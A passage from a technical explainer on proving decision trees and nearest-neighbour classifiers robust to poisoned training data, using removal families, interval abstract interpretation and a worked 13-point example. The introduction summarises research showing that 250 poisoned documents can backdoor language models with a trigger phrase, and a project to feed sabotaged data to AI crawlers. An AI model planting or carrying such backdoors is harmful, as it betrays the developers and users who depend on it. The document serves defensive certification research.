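# Modelling the removal of up to n training points as a set of possible datasets, and representing that set in certification tools

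## Poisoned training data and proofs by over-approximation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of a machine-learning system's training data and inserts new samples or modifies existing ones. A certification tool tries to prove that no such attack, up to a stated size, could have changed a particular prediction. To do so, it has to reason about a whole set of possible training datasets at once, and the tools differ mainly in how they represent that set.

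NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, other researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, and spam filters trained on these messages then blocked more legitimate mail. Both attacks degraded the whole model. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

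Much training data now comes from the public web, where anyone can plant material. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to sabotaged data for AI companies' crawlers to collect. An attacker may need only a little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. These models are far larger than any that the certification tools for trees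 and similar learners handle, but the result is a reason to state the assumption about the attacker as a number of points rather than a percentage.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences into methods that clean the data before training, methods that limit the damage during training, and methods that inspect or repair the finished model. One early cleaning method drops a sample if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. NIST cautions that most protections against attacks on machine learning are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work and that a new attack may defeat them. A proof would cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody has invented yet.

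Suppose an attacker planted at most n points in a training set T, but we don't know which ones. The clean data is T with some group of up to n points removed. The goal is to prove that the learner, the algorithm that turns a training set into a model, would give a particular input the same label whichever group was removed. The obvious method is to remove each possible group in turn, retrain, and compare the predictions. This gives an exact answer for a deterministic learner. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) count the datasets this method requires in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*. With 13 points and up to two removals there are 92: the original, 13 that lack one point and 78 that lack two. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals there are about 10²³, and a computer that trained a million models a second would need billions of years.

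### Learning a decision tree from 13 points

Drews and colleagues built the tool Antidote for decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no tests, or predicates, such as x ≤ 10. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, where the tree assigns a label.

Their example has 13 training points, each with one numerical feature x and a label, white or black. The feature values are 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The points at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black, and the other seven are white. The learner chooses the single predicate of the form x ≤ c, where c is a whole number, that best separates the colours. Only finitely many choices of c matter, since x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 5, for instance, divide the points the same way.

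To compare predicates the learner needs a measure of how mixed a group of points is. A common one is Gini impurity. If pᵢ is the share of the group that belongs to class i, then

Gini = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the classes. This is the chance that two random draws from the group, with the first point put back before the second draw, produce different classes. It is 0 for a group of one colour and, with two classes, at most 0.5. The score of a predicate adds up the impurities of the two groups it creates, each times the number of points in the group:

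score = |left| × Gini(left) + |right| × Gini(right).

A lower score is better. The predicate x ≤ 10 puts nine points on the left, seven white and two black. Their impurity is 7/9 × 2/9 + 2/9 × 7/9, or about 0.35. The four points on the right are all black, with impurity 0, so the score is 9 × 0.35, about 3.1. The predicate x ≤ 11 moves one more black point to the left, which then has seven white and three black points. The impurity there is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the score rises to 10 × 0.42 = 4.2.

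| Predicate | Left side | Right side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 4 | 3 white, 2 black | 4 white, 4 black | 6.4 |
| x ≤ 9 | 6 white, 2 black | 1 white, 4 black | 4.6 |
| x ≤ 10 | 7 white, 2 black | 4 black | 3.1 |
| x ≤ 11 | 7 white, 3 black | 3 black | 4.2 |
| x ≤ 12 | 7 white, 4 black | 2 black | 5.1 |

The learner therefore picks x ≤ 10. Drews and colleagues mistakenly print the score of x ≤ 11 as about 3.2. The error leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes the two predicates look almost tied when their scores differ by more than a point. The size of the gap matters because removing training points shifts every score and could give another predicate the best one.

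The input 5 satisfies the learner's predicate, x ≤ 10, and goes to the left branch, where seven of nine points are white, so the tree labels it white with probability 7/9. The input 18 goes to the right branch, and the tree labels it black with probability 1.

Larger trees repeat the step on each side, and the number of branches can double at every level. Any one input, however, follows a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf, and the rest of the tree has no bearing on its label. Drews and colleagues use this fact to define a learner that builds only the path. It takes the training set and the input together and repeats a short loop, up to a fixed depth:

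1. If all the remaining points have the same label, stop.
2. Find the predicate with the best score on the remaining points. If no predicate divides them, stop.
3. Discard every point that falls on the other side of that predicate from the input.

The learner predicts the most common label among the surviving points. For the input 5, the first pass discards the points at 11 to 14. If the learner may make a second pass, the best predicate on the nine remaining points is x ≤ 0, with a score of 1.75. This pass discards the black point at 0 and leaves seven white points and one black. The prediction is the same as the full tree would give. The change helps a certification tool considerably, because the tool can follow one shrinking collection of points and never has to describe a set of possible trees. But it must start again for every input, and each proof applies only to that input.

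If two predicates tie for the best score, Drews and colleagues let the learner choose either, so a proof has to cover both choices.

Several certification tools work on an even simpler learner, k-nearest-neighbour, which stores the training set and labels a new input by majority vote among the k stored points closest to it. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours of the input 5 in the example are the black point at 4 and the white points at 3 and 7, so the learner labels 5 white.

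### Computing with sets of numbers

Antidote avoids retraining by using abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. Abstract interpretation runs a computation once on a compact description of many possible inputs, and the result describes every output those inputs could produce.

An interval [l, u] stands for every number from l to u. The interval is an abstract element, a compact description of a set, and the set it stands for is its concretisation. A description can cover more than intended. For example, the smallest interval that contains 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 is [0.2, 0.6], and its concretisation also includes 0.3 and 0.57. A description that covers everything it should, and possibly more, is an over-approximation.

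Ordinary operations now need versions that work on intervals, called abstract transformers. Addition adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example [1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205]. Subtraction subtracts the second interval's upper end from the first's lower end, and the second's lower end from the first's upper end, so [1, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 1]. Multiplying by a negative number can turn a lower bound into an upper one, so multiplication takes the smallest and largest of the four products of ends. For example, [−1, 1] × [−3, −2] = [−3, 3]. Division multiplies by the reciprocal and requires that the divisor's interval exclude 0.

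A transformer is sound if its output contains every result that the ordinary operation could give on numbers from the input intervals. For example, adding intervals endpoint by endpoint is sound because if x lies between l and u, and y lies between l′ and u′, then x + y lies between l + l′ and u + u′. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, so the designer of a tool can break a learner into small operations and check the transformer for each one separately.

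Programs also branch, and an analysis may have to allow for both branches. The join merges two abstract elements into one that covers both. For intervals, it takes the smaller of the lower ends and the larger of the upper ends, so the join of [0, 1] and [3, 4] is [0, 4]. Joins keep the analysis small by carrying forward one description instead of two. The result is sound, but it can include values that neither branch could produce, such as 2 in this example.

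At the end of the computation, the tool compares the bounds on each class's score. Suppose a model chooses the class with the higher score, and the analysis has bounded the first class's score by [0.1, 0.2] and the second's by [0.3, 0.4]. The second class wins in every case the analysis covers, which includes every real case, so the prediction is certified. If the bounds are instead [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], they overlap between 0.15 and 0.2. The first class may score higher in some real case, or the overlap may consist entirely of values introduced by over-approximation. The intervals alone are not enough to determine which, so the result is "unknown". A prediction is falsified only when someone produces a concrete case, here an actual reduced dataset, that changes the label. A sound tool can therefore fail to certify a robust prediction, but it never certifies one that is not robust.

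The same method works for datasets as well as numbers. An abstract element represents many training sets, and each step of the learner has a transformer. The analysis still uses intervals, because the learner computes shares, impurities and scores, and each of these becomes a range when the data is uncertain.

### Quantities that vary together

Intervals can give loose bounds on Gini impurity because each interval bounds one quantity separately and doesn't record how quantities depend on each other. Gini impurity sums p × (1 − p) over the classes. If p ranges over [0, 1], so does 1 − p, and interval multiplication gives their product the range [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.25], as Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta point out for this same function in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*. The product could reach 1 only if p and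 1 − p were both 1, which interval multiplication doesn't rule out because it treats the two factors as independent.

The same problem occurs with less extreme ranges. If p lies in [0.6, 0.8], then 1 − p lies in [0.2, 0.4], and the interval product is [0.12, 0.32]. The true range is [0.16, 0.24], less than half as wide. In a decision-tree learner, this extra width carries over from the impurities to the scores. Two predicates whose true scores never cross can then have overlapping intervals, so the analysis must allow for the learner picking either one.

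The way a formula is written can affect how much interval arithmetic overestimates its range. *Interval dependency*, a documentation page for the Python library pyuncertainnumber, compares three versions of the same function over [0, 1]. The version x(1 − x) yields [0, 1], and x − x² does worse, with [−1, 1]. The third version, 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², yields the exact range, [0, 0.25], because x occurs only once, so interval arithmetic cannot give different occurrences of x different values. Rewriting does not always work, however. Kosheleva and colleagues prove that no rearrangement of x³ − xy makes interval arithmetic exact on all inputs.

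Another remedy is to cut the range into pieces, analyse each piece separately and combine the results. With 5,000 pieces, pyuncertainnumber narrows the interval for x(1 − x) to [0, 0.2501], but this takes 5,000 evaluations instead of one. A tool can also replace intervals with a description that records links between quantities. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* illustrates this with the sum of x and −x, which is always 0, though intervals give [−1, 1] when x ranges over [0, 1]. A zonotope, which represents each quantity as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, gives exactly 0 because the shared terms cancel. Such descriptions require more computation. Drews and colleagues chose plain intervals for the numerical part of Antidote, but noted that any other sound description of numbers could replace them.

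## The set of datasets left by removing up to n points

The removal family of a training set T, written Δn(T), contains every dataset that remains after taking between 0 and n points out of T. The number n is the poisoning budget, the assumed maximum number of poisoned points. Drews and colleagues define it as

Δn(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n}.

Here T′ ⊆ T means that every point of T′ is also in T, T \ T′ is the set of points in T but not in T′, and the bars denote the number of points in a set. The family is also the set of all subsets of T with at least |T| − n points. In the 13-point example with n = 2, these are the subsets with 11, 12 or 13 points. The family includes T itself because there may have been no attack.

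Write L(T)(x) for the label that the learner L gives the input x after training on T. The input x is n-poisoning robust if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δn(T).

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, word the condition differently, requiring every dataset in the family to yield the same label i. The two versions are equivalent as long as the family includes T, since i must then be the label that T yields. If the family left T out, every reduced dataset could yield white while T yielded black, and the prediction would still count as robust under the second version.

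L has to include everything the trainer does with the data. For k-nearest-neighbour this often means choosing k as well as taking the vote. A common procedure splits the training set into groups, predicts each group from the others, and keeps the k that makes the fewest errors. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) point out in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that a poisoned point far from x can then change the label predicted for x by changing k, for instance from 3 to 5, without being among the nearest neighbours. They call an earlier method unsound because it checked only the points near x.

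### Inserted points and deleted points

The attacker starts from a clean dataset and adds up to n points, and the trainer sees only the result, T, so undoing the attack means removing points. Each T′ in the family is one dataset from which the attacker may have started. If every T′ yields the same label, so does the real clean dataset, and the trainer doesn't need to identify the poisoned points.

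Adding points to T, instead of removing them, would show what a further attack could do to data that may already be poisoned. It would also produce infinitely many datasets whenever a feature can take any real value, while Δn(T) is always finite.

Li and colleagues describe how a trainer might use the result when the data comes from sources that may be malicious, but the trainer is confident that at most n points are bad. If a tool certifies the prediction for a new input, the trainer uses it. If the tool finds a reduced dataset that gives another label, the trainer discards the prediction as a precaution, since that dataset need not be the real clean one. In the 13-point example, a learner that copies the label of the single nearest point labels the input 5 black because of the point at 4. Without that point, the nearest points are at 3 and 7, both white. The clean data therefore gives white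 if an attacker planted the point at 4, and black if the point is genuine. The prediction is not robust at n = 1 in either case.

The same family has a second reading, in which T is clean and the attacker deletes points from it. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define such an attacker, who removes up to b examples from a clean training set. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, include deletion among six kinds of attack. The computation is identical under both readings, but a certificate means something different:

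| | T may contain inserted points | T is clean |
|---|---|---|
| What T′ stands for | A clean dataset from which the attacker may have started | A dataset that an attacker could leave behind |
| What a certificate means | The clean data would have given the same label | Deleting up to n points would not change the label |
| Attack it concerns | One that may already have happened | One that has not happened |

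One certificate covers every permitted attack on the clean data under the deletion reading, but only the attacks that could have produced this particular T under the insertion reading. If the attacker had inserted different points into the same clean data, the trainer would have a different training set and would need a new proof, which might fail.

The deletion reading also doesn't help a trainer whose data has already lost points, because the clean dataset is then larger than T and so isn't in Δn(T). Meyer and colleagues use a separate family for missing data, the datasets made by adding up to m arbitrary points to T, and describe the removal family as its inverse.

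Deletion is a comparatively weak attack. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) compares attackers who only delete, only insert or only modify training examples, and its method gives the strongest guarantees against those who only delete. The paper explains that deletion leaves a smaller but still clean dataset. A claim of robustness to n removals is therefore stronger if the removals represent undoing insertions than if they represent deletions by an attacker.

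Statisticians study the same set of datasets without assuming an attacker, in what they call robustness auditing, to see whether dropping a few observations would overturn a result. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) compares the coefficients that ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear model, gives on the full data with those it gives on every subset that lacks at most k observations. Under mild conditions on the data, the method is provably robust when k is much smaller than the number of observations. This result is about the fitted coefficients, not the single predicted label that n-poisoning robustness concerns.

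### Counting the family

There are C(|T|, i) ways to choose i points to remove from T, where C(m, i) = m! / (i!(m − i)!). Adding up the possible values of i gives

|Δn(T)| = C(|T|, 0) + C(|T|, 1) + … + C(|T|, n).

The first term, 1, counts T itself. Drews and colleagues write the sum starting at i = 1, which leaves T out, although their count of 92 for the 13-point example includes it. Li, Wang and Wang (2022) also leave T out of a four-point example in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, where they count 10 possible clean datasets for n = 2 and 14 for n = 3 instead of 11 and 15. The omission doesn't affect their proofs, because the definition of robustness compares every reduced dataset with T anyway.

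For a fixed n, the number of possible datasets grows roughly as |T|ⁿ, where |T| is the size of the training set. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes certifying a single deletion by retraining directly. For the 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens used in Drews and colleagues' experiments, this takes 13,008 models, one for the full data and one for each missing point. Allowing up to two removals takes about 85 million models. There are about 10¹⁴¹ possible datasets at n = 50 and about 10⁴³² at n = 192.

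Almost all of these datasets have the full n points removed. With 1,000 points and n = 10, about 99% of the roughly 10²³ datasets have exactly ten removed. An introductory example by Drews and colleagues uses only those datasets and T itself. This smaller set is nearly as large as the full one, but it represents an attacker who planted either ten points or none, so a proof over it would not directly cover an attacker who planted three.

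### The largest budget an input can withstand

Every dataset that lacks at most n points also lacks at most n + 1, so the families are nested:

Δ0(T) ⊆ Δ1(T) ⊆ Δ2(T) ⊆ …

An input that is robust at n is therefore robust at every smaller budget, and a reduced dataset that changes the input's label at n also does so at every larger budget. If some removal can change the label, there is a largest n at which the input is truly robust. Chen and colleagues call this number the certified radius. Gao and colleagues instead define robustness as the smallest budget at which an attack makes the prediction wrong, which is 0 if the prediction is already wrong and one more than that largest n if the prediction is correct and there are two possible labels.

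The 13-point example is small enough to work out by hand. Here the learner uses the three nearest neighbours and, when two points are equally far from the input, prefers the one with the smaller value.

| Input | Label | Largest n at which it is robust | A removal that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | 1 | points at 1 and 2 |
| 12 | black | 2 | points at 11, 12 and 13 |
| 5 | white | 4 | points at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 |

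For the input 5, six white points are closer than the second-nearest black point, which is at 0. Removing any four points leaves at least two of those six, enough to win a vote among the three nearest points. Removing five can leave only the white point at 9, which the black points at 4 and 0 then outvote. At n = 7, no learner that predicts only labels it has seen can guarantee the label white, because the attacker could have planted all seven white points, and removing them leaves only black ones.

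Nesting also makes it possible to search for the threshold without trying every n. Drews and colleagues start at n = 1 and double n as long as their tool can still certify some test input. When every proof fails, they use binary search between the last success and the failure. The largest n that a sound tool certifies is a lower bound on the true threshold, and finding a reduced dataset that changes the predicted label gives an upper bound. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes both kinds of bound for attacks that change training labels, since trying every subset takes exponential time.

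Li and colleagues prove a related property for nearest-neighbour votes with a fixed k. If removing some i of the k + i points closest to the input changes the majority, then removing j points, for any larger j, can change it too. This is because removing the same i points and the next j − i neighbours leaves the same k voters. Binary search can therefore find the smallest number of nearby points that any successful removal must include. With a budget of 180, this takes 8 checks instead of as many as 180.

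### Duplicate points

Drews and colleagues define T as a set, which cannot contain the same item twice, but real training data can have duplicate rows. If two rows have identical features and the same label, a set merges them into one point, which affects both the learner and the removal budget. Suppose the black point at 4 appears twice, and the learner again copies the single nearest label for the input 5. If the rows are merged, one removal turns the predicted label white, but if they are kept separate, it takes two. For a learner that counts votes or computes impurities, merging can change the prediction before any points are removed, so the proof would apply to a different dataset from the one used for training.

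*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) also treats training data as a set. Its defence trains separate models on separate parts of the data, and assigns each point to a part by its content. Gao and colleagues use multisets, which keep repeated items, and had to adapt that assignment rule to handle the repeats. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses multisets as well. A simple remedy for the removal family is to number every row, so that no two points are identical and the definition works unchanged. The sum of binomials then counts ways of removing rows, some of which leave the same data. For example, there are three ways to remove one row from the rows A, A and B, but only two different results.

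### Limits of a certificate

A certificate proves that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of a learner that answers "negative" whatever its training data. Its predictions are certifiable for any budget, but they are wrong on every positive input. The input 0 in the table above is a milder case. Its label, white, is robust at n = 1, although the only training point at 0 is black. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that the definition doesn't depend on the true label, because users seldom know the true label of a new input.

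When the true labels of test inputs are known, researchers can report certified accuracy, which *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) defines as a lower bound on the share of inputs that keep the correct label under attack. Guaranteeing a correct prediction for a new input requires a further assumption. Balcan and colleagues give such a guarantee if the true labelling rule belongs to a class chosen in advance and the attacker corrupted no more than a stated fraction of the data.

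A certificate also covers only one input. Certificates for several inputs with the same T, learner and n all hold at once, since every dataset in the family leaves all of those labels unchanged. But when several inputs are not robust, there may be no single dataset that changes all their labels. At n = 5, neither the input 5 nor the input 12 in the table is robust. Changing the first label requires removing at least five white points, and changing the second requires removing at least three black points, so no dataset in Δ5(T) changes both. The share of test inputs that are not robust can therefore overstate the damage that any single attack could do. Levine and Feizi contrast such pointwise guarantees with distributional ones, which bound a model's average accuracy on data from the same source as the clean training set but don't guarantee the prediction for any particular input.

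Finally, the proof assumes that the budget n is large enough; it does not establish this. If the attacker planted n + 1 points, the clean dataset lies outside the family and may give a different label. The same is true if the attacker altered an existing point, because removing the altered version does not restore the original.

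## Representing the set by one dataset and a removal budget

Instead of listing every dataset in Δn(T), Antidote represents them all by the pair ⟨T, n⟩, where T is the training set and n is the maximum number of removals. With 1,000 training points and up to ten removals, it stores the 1,000 points and the number 10 in place of about 10²³ datasets. Drews and colleagues regard this representation as the main novelty of their technique.

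The concretisation of ⟨T, n⟩ is Δn(T) by definition, so the analysis starts without any over-approximation. Later steps change only the dataset T and the number n. This is enough because a decision-tree learner scores a predicate by counting how many points of each class fall on each side. Removing up to n points lowers a count by at most n, so the tool can bound every count regardless of which points are missing. It still stores the points themselves because it has to check which of them satisfy the next predicate.

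### The best pair for a collection of datasets

As the learner runs, it can choose different predicates for different reduced datasets, and the resulting datasets may no longer form a removal family. The tool then needs a dataset and removal budget that together cover all of these datasets and as few others as possible.

Take any non-empty collection of datasets. Let U be its union, the set of all points that appear in at least one of the datasets, and let s be the number of points in the smallest one. A pair ⟨S, m⟩ covers the collection if every dataset in it is a subset of S and has at least |S| − m points. So S must contain U, and |S| − m can be at most s. The pair

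⟨U, |U| − s⟩

meets both conditions, and it stands for all subsets of U with at least s points. Any other covering pair uses a dataset S that contains U and allows subsets down to size s or smaller, so it includes all of these datasets too. No covering pair is more precise.

The best pair therefore keeps only the union and the smallest size. Suppose a collection contains only two datasets from the 13-point example, one missing the points at 0 and 1 and the other missing the points at 13 and 14. Their union is the full training set and the smallest size is 11, so the best pair is ⟨T, 2⟩, which represents 92 datasets instead of two. No pair can express the assumption that an attacker planted either ten points or none. The best pair for that collection is ⟨T, 10⟩, which also includes datasets with one to nine points removed.

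In abstract interpretation, the rule that turns a collection into its best description is called an abstraction function, written α, and the function γ maps an abstract element to its concretisation. The two form a Galois connection if α(C) lies below an abstract element a exactly when the collection C is contained in γ(a), as Vedantham, Zhang and colleagues set out in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Static Analysis*. Drews and colleagues give α only for removal families, where it returns ⟨T, n⟩, but the formula above extends it to every non-empty collection.

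### Comparing and merging pairs

One pair lies below another, written ⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩, when

T₁ ⊆ T₂ and n₁ ≤ n₂ − |T₂ \ T₁|.

The second condition is needed because a dataset drawn from T₁ already lacks every point that only T₂ contains, and each of those points counts as a removal from T₂. Since T₁ is a subset of T₂, the condition is equivalent to |T₁| − n₁ ≥ |T₂| − n₂, which means the smallest dataset in Δn₁(T₁) is at least as large as the smallest in Δn₂(T₂). If neither budget exceeds the size of its dataset, ⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ holds exactly when Δn₁(T₁) is contained in Δn₂(T₂).

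The 2020 conference paper gives the second condition as n₂ ≤ n₁ − |T₁ \ T₂|. This must be a mistake, because it would place ⟨T, 3⟩ below ⟨T, 2⟩, but in the paper's example ⟨T, 3⟩ correctly represents more datasets. The order is correct in Drews's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation*, and in the version that Drews and colleagues published in 2023.

The join of two pairs is

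⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, n′⟩, where n′ = max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁).

To see that it is sound, take any dataset D in Δn₁(T₁). D is a subset of T₁, so it is also a subset of T₁ ∪ T₂. It lacks the |T₂ \ T₁| points of the union that belong only to T₂, and at most n₁ points removed from T₁. It therefore lacks at most |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁ points, which is no more than n′. The same argument with the roles reversed covers the datasets in Δn₂(T₂).

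The join is also the tightest pair that covers both families. Subtracting n′ from the size of the union gives the smaller of |T₁| − n₁ and |T₂| − n₂, the size of the smallest dataset in either family. Because the join depends only on a union and a minimum, merging several pairs gives the same result in any order.

Even the best pair can include datasets that neither family contains. In the 13-point example, let T₁ be the nine points with x ≤ 10 and T₂ the ten points with x ≤ 11, each with a budget of 2. T₂ has one point that T₁ lacks, so the join is ⟨T₂, 3⟩. The two families together contain 92 different datasets, but the join represents 176. The 84 extra datasets all keep the point at 11 but lack three of the other nine points. After a join, the budget may therefore exceed the number of points the attacker could have planted.

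Drews and colleagues also define a meet, which describes the datasets that two pairs have in common. Its dataset is T₁ ∩ T₂, and its budget is the smaller of n₁ − |T₁ \ T₂| and n₂ − |T₂ \ T₁|. If either number is negative, the pairs have no dataset in common. Unlike the join, the meet is exact, but Antidote doesn't need it.

### An element for "no dataset"

Sometimes a branch of the analysis is impossible, and the tool needs an abstract element that adds nothing when it joins the branch to another. Drews and colleagues use ⟨∅, 0⟩ for this purpose and call it the identity of the join. But ⟨∅, 0⟩ stands for one dataset, the empty one, and the join has to cover it. Applied literally, the formula gives

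⟨T, n⟩ ⊔ ⟨∅, 0⟩ = ⟨T, max(|T| + 0, 0 + n)⟩ = ⟨T, |T|⟩.

This pair stands for every subset of T, including the empty set, and no prediction could be certified from it. The paper's example joins the nine points with x ≤ 10, at a budget of 2, to ⟨∅, 0⟩ and keeps the budget at 2, but by the formula it would rise to 9.

The remedy is to add a separate element ⊥ whose concretisation contains no datasets, and to define the join of ⊥ with any pair as that pair. Both the conference paper and Drews already use ⊥ for an empty meet, and the dissertation also uses it in the test for datasets of a single class. The later results are unchanged as long as ⊥ also replaces ⟨∅, 0⟩ wherever the analysis joins an empty list of pairs.

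### Filtering by one predicate

The learner repeatedly chooses a predicate and discards the points on the other side of it from the input. Write T_φ for the points of T that satisfy a predicate φ, and T_¬φ for those that do not. The abstract transformer for keeping the points that satisfy φ is

⟨T, n⟩ → ⟨T_φ, min(n, |T_φ|)⟩.

The minimum only prevents the budget from exceeding the number of points left. For example, x ≤ 0 leaves one of the 13 points, so a budget of n = 2 falls to 1.

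This step is exact. If a dataset lacks at most n points of T, the part of it that satisfies φ lacks at most n points of T_φ, so the new pair covers every possible result. Conversely, adding all of T_¬φ to any subset of T_φ that lacks at most n of its points gives a dataset in Δn(T), and filtering that dataset by φ gives back the subset. Every dataset in the new pair can therefore occur, if the learner chooses φ on all the datasets it starts from.

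The filtered pair doesn't record how many removals took place on the other side. If both removals in an n = 2 attack were of points above 10, all nine points up to 10 remain, but the pair for each side still has a budget of 2. This affects the scoring of predicates, which uses both sides, but not the filtering, which follows only one.

Meyer and colleagues filter their removal family in the same way. For missing data, a point that the analysis adds back after a filter must also satisfy the predicate, so they attach the predicate to the description of the points that may be added. Removal doesn't need this step because every possible point is already in T.

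### Bounding the class probabilities

The learner's estimate of the probability of class i is the share of the remaining points that belong to it. If cᵢ points of T have label i, this share is cᵢ/|T|. The plain transformer bounds the numerator and the denominator separately and divides the two intervals:

[max(0, cᵢ − n), cᵢ] / [|T| − n, |T|].

The nine points with x ≤ 10 include seven white and two black. With n = 2, the white count lies in [5, 7] and the total in [7, 9]. Dividing these intervals gives a white probability in [5/9, 1]. The lower end, 5/9, is impossible because removing two white points also reduces the total to seven, so the lowest possible probability is 5/7.

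A tighter transformer gives this value directly. To make the share of class i as low as possible, remove as many points of class i as the budget allows, and to make it as high as possible, remove points of the other classes. This gives

[max(0, cᵢ − n) / (|T| − n), min(cᵢ, |T| − n) / (|T| − n)].

Using the full budget always produces the extreme values. This is because each removal from class i lowers that class's share, or leaves it unchanged if all the points belong to class i, and each removal from another class raises it. Drews and colleagues describe the same calculation as an average of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each point in class i. The lower bound is the average of the |T| − n smallest numbers, and the upper bound is the average of the |T| − n largest. Their published definition uses the plain form because it makes the method's correctness easier to see, but the implementation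 uses the tighter form. If n equals |T|, every point may have been removed, and the transformer returns [0, 1] for each class.

The two forms give the following intervals in the 13-point example when n = 2:

| Points | Class | Plain form | Tighter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 (7 white, 2 black) | white | [5/9, 1] | [5/7, 1] |
| x ≤ 10 | black | [0, 2/7] | [0, 2/7] |
| x > 10 (4 black) | white | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
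| x > 10 | black | [1/2, 2] | [1, 1] |

The last row includes probabilities as high as 2. The plain form is still sound because the interval contains the true value, 1, but the impossible values make later calculations much less precise.

Meyer and colleagues give the bounds as part of a more general formula that also covers missing points and changed labels, and they prove that their transformer is precise. When only removals are possible, their bounds equal the tighter ones above. They also let the user specify which points are suspect. For example, if only the points at 0 and 1 could be fake, the budget of 2 allows at most one white point and one black point to be removed from the left side. The white probability then lies between 6/8 and 7/8, a narrower range than [5/7, 1].

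### Impurity and score

The abstract version of Gini impurity applies interval arithmetic to the usual formula. If ιᵢ is the interval for the probability of class i, the impurity lies in

Σ ιᵢ × ([1, 1] − ιᵢ).

For the points with x ≤ 10 and n = 2, the tighter probabilities give [5/7, 1] × [0, 2/7] for white and [0, 2/7] × [5/7, 1] for black. Each product is [0, 2/7], so the impurity lies in [0, 4/7], or about [0, 0.57]. The true maximum is about 0.41, when two white points are missing. Interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it treats the two factors in each product as independent.

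The plain probabilities give looser bounds, widening the impurity on the left to about [0, 0.73]. On the right, where only black points remain and the true impurity is always 0, they give [1/2, 2] × [−1, 1/2] = [−2, 1] for black and 0 for white, whereas the tighter probabilities give exactly 0. Impurity can't be negative, and allowing negative values would make the lower bound on the score of x ≤ 10 too low. The choice between the two forms therefore matters when the tool compares predicates, as well as when it compares classes at the end.

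The score also depends on the size of each side, which becomes an interval too, since a pair ⟨T, n⟩ allows sizes from |T| − n to |T|. Write ent# for the impurity interval and |⟨T, n⟩| for the size interval [|T| − n, |T|]. The abstract score of φ is

|⟨T, n⟩_φ| × ent#(⟨T, n⟩_φ) + |⟨T, n⟩_¬φ| × ent#(⟨T, n⟩_¬φ),

where the subscripts mean that the pair has first gone through the filter. This is sound, since each operation in it is sound, but it combines several sources of looseness. It bounds a side's size separately from its impurity, although both depend on the same removals, and it gives each side the full budget. With n = 2 the interval for x ≤ 10 thus allows two removals on the left and another two on the right.

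### Finding every predicate that might be best

The learner picks the predicate with the lowest score on a single dataset. A dataset paired with a removal budget gives each predicate an interval of scores, so the tool has to keep every predicate that could score lowest on some dataset in the set. It keeps all predicates whose lower end is no greater than the smallest upper end among the intervals.

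Suppose four predicates have the score intervals A = [1, 3], B = [2, 4], C = [2.5, 6] and D = [3.5, 5]. The smallest upper end is 3, from A. The tool keeps A, B and C, and drops D because A scores at most 3 on every dataset and D scores at least 3.5. It keeps C even though C's score may be as high as 6, because C could score 2.5 on a dataset where A scores 3.

For the general proof, let φ be the predicate that the learner chooses on some dataset, and let A be the predicate that sets the threshold. On that dataset, φ's score is at most A's score, which is at most the threshold. The lower end of φ's interval is at most φ's score, so it is also at most the threshold, and the tool keeps φ. The same reasoning applies to each predicate that ties for the best score.

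A further difficulty is that the learner never chooses a predicate that puts all the points on one side. Whether a predicate does this can depend on which points are missing. In the 13-point example, x ≤ 0 separates the point at 0 from the rest, but it divides nothing if that point is absent. Drews and colleagues therefore distinguish predicates that divide every dataset in the family from those that divide at least one:

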